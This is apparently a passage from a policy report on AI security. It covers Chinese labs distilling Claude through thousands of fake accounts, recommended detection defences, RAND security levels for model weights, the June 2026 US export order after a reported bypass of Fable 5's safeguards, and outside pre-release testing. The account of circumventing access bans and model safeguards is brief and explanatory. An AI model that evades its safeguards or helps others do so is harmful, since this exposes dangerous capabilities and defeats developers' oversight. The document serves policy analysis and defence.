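Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, estimated in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that MiniMax and Moonshot had obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude. He thought this was enough to meaningfully affect the later stages of training. He considered DeepSeek's share negligible. It comes to about 1.5 to 4 billion tokens, on his assumption of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The agencies nevertheless discuss DeepSeek first and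 at the greatest length.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. The figure isn't the full cost of developing the model, and DeepSeek's technical report said that it excluded earlier research and experiments. But distilled data is cheap. At $15 per million output tokens, a price Anthropic has charged for its mid-range models, all the use by DeepSeek that Anthropic detected would have cost less than $60,000. DeepSeek may have taken far more from other companies, but the agencies give no amount.

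Lambert and other sceptics argue that distillation mostly helps at an early stage, when a developer can use another model's answers to start its own model on a new kind of task. The largest gains now come from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems many times and training strengthens whatever worked. The model has to produce these attempts itself, which takes a lot of computing power, and the developer has to build suitable problems and reliable ways to check the answers. Beren (2026) points out in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that DeepSeek trained one version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, without examples of reasoning to start from, and that this worked, though less efficiently. Beren works at the AI company Zyphra, which also distils other companies' models, so he is not neutral either.

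The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, makes the best case on the other side. Its *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) argues that American models can also help with reinforcement learning, by grading the attempts of the model being trained. Anthropic saw DeepSeek using Claude this way, although Lambert thinks the scale was too small to have a substantial effect. CNAS also cites a Fudan University researcher who said Chinese AI companies must end their "reliance on shortcuts", and argues that such capable companies would not invest in distillation if it did not help them.

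Distillation probably does pay off, but even a modest improvement would justify the cost, since 400 billion tokens would cost only about $6 million at the same price. CNAS also says that the Claude data, even divided among the three companies, exceeded the 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples used for R1 "by orders of magnitude". An equal split would give each company about 8 to 20 times as much, but DeepSeek actually got less than 6.4 billion tokens.

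In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, found patchy evidence that distillation could let a company reach similar abilities with several times less computing power. It doubted that this would make up for a tenfold disadvantage, and in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.AI combined. Small models are also limited in how much they can learn from distillation. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into other models, one with 32 billion weights scored 73% on a mathematics competition on which R1 scored 80%, while one with 1.5 billion scored 29%.

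Epoch AI also found from spending records that final training runs made up only a minority of MiniMax's and Z.AI's research computing, so both were spending heavily on other work, including experiments. A company that mainly copied other models should need fewer experiments. MiniMax devoted a larger share to final training than Z.AI did, which fits its heavier use of Claude, but Epoch AI considered the evidence inconclusive.

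The direct test would be to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS acknowledges that no outside analyst has the model or the data, and that the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Without that test, several-fold savings are still too large to dismiss, especially for companies short of chips. But they suggest that distillation is a valuable supplement to the companies' own research, a description the agencies explicitly rejected. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* takes a similar view, and predicts that ending distillation would temporarily set back some Chinese companies, with the independent ones hurt most.

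### Is it theft?

The companies have said little. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not publicly answered Anthropic's allegations when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* in February.

The Chinese government responded the day after the advisory. The foreign ministry told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance". According to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, the commerce ministry called the allegations groundless but also defended distillation as a neutral technique that developers use everywhere,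 including in the United States. The ministry accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies.

The charge of a double standard is partly fair. American developers distil rivals' models too, and Lambert writes that the terms of service have long banned using outputs to build competing models, yet no one has acted against smaller developers. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* points out that authors, artists and media companies are suing American AI companies for training on their work without permission. CNAS defines "adversarial distillation" partly by who benefits, so the same conduct by a French company would not qualify. But using thousands of fake accounts to get around a ban on access is not normal research practice, and the commerce ministry's defence of distillation in general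 doesn't address it.

Breaking a company's terms of service is a breach of contract. Trade secret theft requires a secret, and the answers a company sells to its customers are not obviously secret. A model's hidden reasoning is more likely to qualify, because companies try to keep it from users. Toner suggests that distillation might also be trade secret theft if it let a competitor recreate a company's training data. The fake accounts could raise separate questions of fraud.

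Economic espionage would be even harder to prove, because prosecutors would also have to show that the company intended or knew that the Chinese state would benefit. A jury convicted Linwei Ding of that crime, but the judge later acquitted him of it because the evidence of his intent was too weak. A government's awareness of what a company did is not evidence of the company's intentions. In April 2026 a House committee unanimously approved a bill to identify and punish foreign companies that extract American models' abilities. The bill would be less necessary if existing law clearly covered those companies' conduct.

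### The recommended defences

The agencies asked American AI companies to do three things. The first was to look for suspicious use, such as new accounts that immediately reach their limits or subscriptions with far more traffic than one person could generate. A single prompt usually looks harmless, but Anthropic says that tens of thousands of variations on it, arriving from hundreds of coordinated accounts, reveal distillation.

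The agencies also recommended subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, for example by reducing the depth of reasoning, without telling them. This makes the copied data less useful, and a distiller who doesn't know about the change has no reason to switch accounts. However, a company could mistake a large business customer for a distiller and secretly give it worse answers. The agencies say that safety researchers and outside evaluators should be told about such changes, but a company can only tell them if it recognises who they are.

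Finally, the agencies want AI companies, cloud platforms and resellers to share what they find, because each sees only part of a campaign. This may be the hardest to arrange. Amazon's cloud service promises not to share customers' prompts or the answers with the companies that made the models, so Anthropic may be unable to see distillation of Claude there. SecureWorld adds that the agencies did not say who would organise the sharing or what legal protection participants would have.

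## The protective advice, and whether it is enough for frontier AI companies

The security services' advice to companies reflects a judgement that too much security can stifle the innovation it is supposed to protect. McCallum made this point at Stanford when he said it would be a "false victory" to make the average start-up as hard a target as MI5. He is surely right about a company with ten employees and an unproven product. But a frontier AI company, one that develops the most capable models of its time, has far more money to spend on security and far more for a foreign state to steal.

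### Five principles and a guide for start-ups

NZSIS's *Five Principles to Secure Innovation* fits the 2023 advice onto a single page:

1. Know the threats. A company should understand how a hostile state might reach its technology: through insiders, hacking, physical entry, foreign travel, investment, foreign laws or suppliers.
2. Secure your business environment. A board member should take charge of security. The company should work out which assets it could not afford to lose, protect them with barriers and access controls, and plan for a breach.
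3. Secure your products. Engineers should build security in from the start, and managers should keep track of the company's intellectual property and expertise.
4. Secure your partnerships. The company should check who its investors, suppliers and collaborators are, decide in advance what to share with them, and write protections into contracts.
5. Secure your growth. A company that expands abroad should consider export controls, local laws and travel security. One that is hiring should screen applicants and train staff.

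The last two principles deal with routes Wray had described, such as investments, joint ventures and recruited insiders, which a firewall does little to stop. But the principles don't specify how strong any of the protections should be, so a company could follow all five and still be prepared only for a careless employee and not for an intelligence service.

Secure Innovation, the fuller guidance, began as a British scheme. MI5's protective arm, the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), wrote it with the National Cyber Security Centre and people from the technology sector. All five countries adopted it on 28 October 2024, and ODNI's *Five Eyes Launch Shared Security Advice Campaign for Tech Startups* (2024) promised "cost-effective measures that companies can take from day one". Each country publishes its own version. The British one includes a quick start guide, separate advice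 for early investors, and an online questionnaire that produces an action plan. More than 500 British companies had made a plan by the launch, according to Security on Screen's *Five Eyes launch shared security advice campaign for tech startups*, but that figure doesn't show how many carried out their plans.

The American version of the guidance, as quoted by MeriTalk, says that "it is not possible to protect everything against every threat", especially for small companies, and advises readers to set priorities. The advice is voluntary. Hampton said at Stanford that agencies like his could no longer prescribe what companies must do. NPSA's *Secure Innovation* (2023), the British booklet for companies, opens by praising international partnerships and the UK's international workforce.

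### What the 84% figure shows

British universities have had similar advice since 2019 through a campaign called Trusted Research. It aims to help academics collaborate abroad with some understanding of the risks, and McCallum presented it at Stanford as a success. He said that "we recently did a survey", and that 84% of the universities given the guidance had changed how they made decisions.

The figure almost certainly comes from a survey by the Association of Research Managers and Administrators, but the published versions of the result are weaker than McCallum's. NPSA's *Trusted Research Evaluation Framework* (2024) reports that 84% of the institutions surveyed had "begun to change their processes" in response to the campaign. The University of Stirling's *Report recommends new resource for researchers involved in international collaborations* also reports that 84% of organisations had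 begun to adapt to the risks, but that only 33% thought they had finished.

Even the careful version relies on what universities reported about themselves. It also can't isolate the effect of the campaign, because the government was tightening its rules on research at the same time, and universities would have changed their processes to comply even without a campaign. Times Higher Education's *Research security checks ‘cost universities £11 million a year’* (2023) describes a study by the same association in which one in five institutions spent £50,000 to £100,000 a year directly on checking whether collaborations would break the new rules.

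A survey about processes also doesn't measure whether less research reached foreign intelligence services. MI5's Espionage Alert of September 2026, about academics who had contributed to a Chinese institute's projects, is a discouraging sign, though some of that work may predate the campaign, and MI5 might have found more of it if there had been no campaign.

There is better evidence that the campaign did not close universities off. According to NPSA's *Trusted Research* page, UK research collaborations with China grew by 34.7% from 2018 to 2021, about four times as fast as those with the US or Germany. That is a good result by McCallum's standard if the collaborations were mostly harmless.

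The advice has gradually become less optional for academics. The University of St Andrews' *Trusted Research* page says that funders increasingly ask applicants for written assurances about security, and that a university that fails to provide for security could lose funding or break its contracts. Chatham House's *How the UK should protect its science and tech research* (2026) argues for a more systemic approach. Start-ups that take no public money don't face this pressure from funders.

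### RAND's five levels

McCallum spoke of the *average* start-up, which leaves room for exceptions. MI5 has to be a hard target because foreign states will spend heavily to get at its secrets. So how hard a target an AI company needs to be depends on how much a state would spend to get its models.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, identifies 38 ways to steal model weights and estimates which attackers could manage each one. It also defines five security levels by the strongest attacker a company should be able to stop.

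| Security level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state services on a standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
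| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Frontier companies spend billions of dollars a year developing their models, so even a billion dollars might be a reasonable price for a state that badly wanted to steal one.

Even well below the top of its scale, RAND recommends that a company keep its weights on a small number of closely controlled systems, cut the number of people who can reach them, encrypt them even while the model is running, and have a programme for catching insiders. At level 4, the company also has to expect an intelligence service to bribe or threaten its staff and tamper with its equipment. Level 5 requires measures that few commercial companies have used: networks for training and research with no connection to the outside, physical limits on how much data can leave a building, and purpose-built hardware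 that lets people use a model without exposing its weights. RAND thought that no company could reach level 5 at the time, and that getting there would probably take help from national security agencies.

In May 2026 *SL5 Standard for AI Security* offered a first set of requirements for the top security level. Its abstract calls for standards that are "productivity-optimised", so even people designing defences against the most capable states worry about slowing the work down.

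### Where the companies stand

No frontier company publishes an audited security level. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, AI security researcher Lisa Thiergart estimated that most frontier companies were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of level 4. Thiergart acknowledged that none of this was "publicly stated anywhere". If the estimate is right, most frontier companies could not stop a routine operation by a leading intelligence service.

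When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it listed more than 100 controls. Two people must approve any access to model weights, and the company limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Because the files are so large, this limit means a thief would have to go unnoticed for much longer to copy them. But Anthropic aimed these controls mainly at sophisticated attackers without state backing, and its policy excluded state programmes that specifically target the company. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 used RAND's security scale. It recommended level 4 only for models that could automate AI research, and lower levels for other dangerous abilities.

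So "false victory" is a poor reason for leaving model weights at level 2 or 3. Weights are files, and a company can restrict access to them without forbidding its researchers to talk to one another. Researchers who study or modify a model need to work with its weights, and every extra approval slows them down, but a company with enough money to train a frontier model can bear much of that delay.

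RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five levels to the methods and design knowledge that improve AI systems, and finds 44 ways to steal this knowledge. These insights are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, and a brief conversation can pass one on. Limits on outgoing data don't prevent that. A company would have to divide its research so that each person knew only part of it, and vet its staff much more closely.

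Both measures have the kind of drawbacks McCallum feared. Researchers make progress partly by hearing about one another's failures, and compartments prevent that. Private employers also lack the government records that MI5 can use to vet its own recruits, so they may be tempted to use nationality as a substitute. That would revive the profiling problem that followed the China Initiative. Vetting at hiring might not have caught Linwei Ding, because the contacts that mattered in his case came three years after Google hired him.

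### The export controls of June 2026

Until June 2026, the American government mostly left the security of frontier models to the companies. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without a licence. Fable was a restricted version of Mythos for general use, and Anthropic had released it that week.

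The Commerce Department issued the directive to suspend access, a US official confirmed, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter. Early accounts differed over who had acted, partly because Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) referred only to "the US government". The Department of War's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk in February was a separate measure. Commerce did not publish the letter, but News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes from a copy that Bloomberg saw. The letter required "an individually-validated license" before any export or transfer and threatened civil and criminal penalties.

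The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The letter relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets Commerce require a licence where it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. This use of them was new. Commerce had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology, and it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software remotely is not an export.

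Misuse, rather than theft, prompted the order. According to Anthropic, officials believed someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards, which might have exposed its hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and found only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. The company supported letting the government block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked Lutnick what evidence he had and whether Commerce had followed the interagency process that the law requires for emerging technologies. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the responsible Commerce bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required.

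On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June Commerce withdrew the June letter's controls on both models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first.

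For eighteen days, the law went far beyond anything the Five Eyes had advised, but it did little about espionage. It did not require Anthropic to guard its weights any better, and the licence requirement would not have stopped a spy who had already copied them. It also locked out Anthropic's foreign researchers, which is roughly what McCallum and Vigneault had hoped to avoid when they defended openness to foreign talent. A minimum security standard for weights would have fitted the chiefs' warnings much better.

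### Would tighter security be worth it?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for much tighter security in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that the leading companies were in effect handing their most important secrets to the Chinese Communist Party, and that the United States would lose its advantage just when it needed time to make powerful AI safe. RAND's 2026 report makes a milder version of the same point: leaked insights could erode technological leads and, in some cases, make dangerous abilities easier to acquire. Stolen weights carry a further risk, because whoever has a copy can remove the model's refusals and run it where the company can't watch for misuse or close accounts.

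The main objection is that secrecy also does harm. Vigneault said at Stanford that Western universities should keep attracting talent from everywhere, "including from China". Foreign researchers do much of the work at American AI companies, so a policy that drove them away could hurt the United States more than spying does, and could send some of them to work for the rivals it is worried about. Hampton saw no trade-off, calling security and innovation "entirely compatible". That is plausible when a start-up chooses better passwords, but much less so when a laboratory stops its teams from talking to each other.

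Secrecy may also make a race more dangerous. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a secret American crash programme to build superhuman AI would alarm China and invite sabotage. The paper is concerned with a government project, and it favours protecting model weights from terrorists. But the same worry applies to company laboratories, because a rival that cannot see a laboratory's work may assume the worst. It is hard to know how much this worry should count, because a rival that can see the work may also copy it, which would keep the race close.

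Other critics doubt that a thief would gain so much. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are only months behind the leading ones, so stealing a leading model gives a temporary advantage over those already available for free. The four members of Congress similarly asked whether open-weight models could already do what had worried Commerce. If they could, locking up one company's model would achieve little.

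The usual reply is that companies have stronger models than the ones they sell. For example, when Anthropic released Fable that June, it tightly limited access to the more capable Mythos because of its hacking abilities, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic says has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). A thief would go for the unreleased model, which is further ahead of the best free one than public rankings suggest. A few months can also matter a great deal if the stolen model is good at finding unfixed software flaws.

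The open-weight argument therefore weakens the case for guarding models that are a year old, but has little bearing on the newest ones. This suggests concentrating the strictest protection on a few unreleased models and relaxing it as they age. That would cost less than applying MI5's level of security to the whole company, and most staff could work normally.

### Letting testers in

Measures that keep spies out of an AI company may also block the people who check whether its models are safe. According to *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines* (Constantin, 2026), Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, asked American and Chinese developers on 5 December 2026 to let outside experts test new models before public release. Metreweli also proposed crisis hotlines with China.

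Metreweli's reason was that "released models cannot be recalled". This is true of open-weight and stolen models, but not of a model that runs only on its developer's computers, as Anthropic showed when it switched off Fable 5. In the same speech, published by the British government as *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 5 December 2026*, Metreweli warned against nations "throwing up walls around sovereign capability" when they depend on one another.

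Testing conflicts only partly with secrecy. Before Fable's launch, Anthropic's own teams, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours trying to break the model's safeguards. Testers can do most of this work by sending the model prompts, without access to the weights. Some tests need more access, such as retraining a model to find out what it could do without its safeguards. A company can let outsiders run those tests on its own machines, under the same two-person rule as its staff. It would still have to decide which outsiders to trust, and each one it admits is another person an intelligence service might recruit.

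It is even harder to trust testers from another country. If Chinese companies took up Metreweli's request, they would have to show unreleased models to independent testers, and they would have good reason to wonder whether any of the foreign testers worked for MI6.
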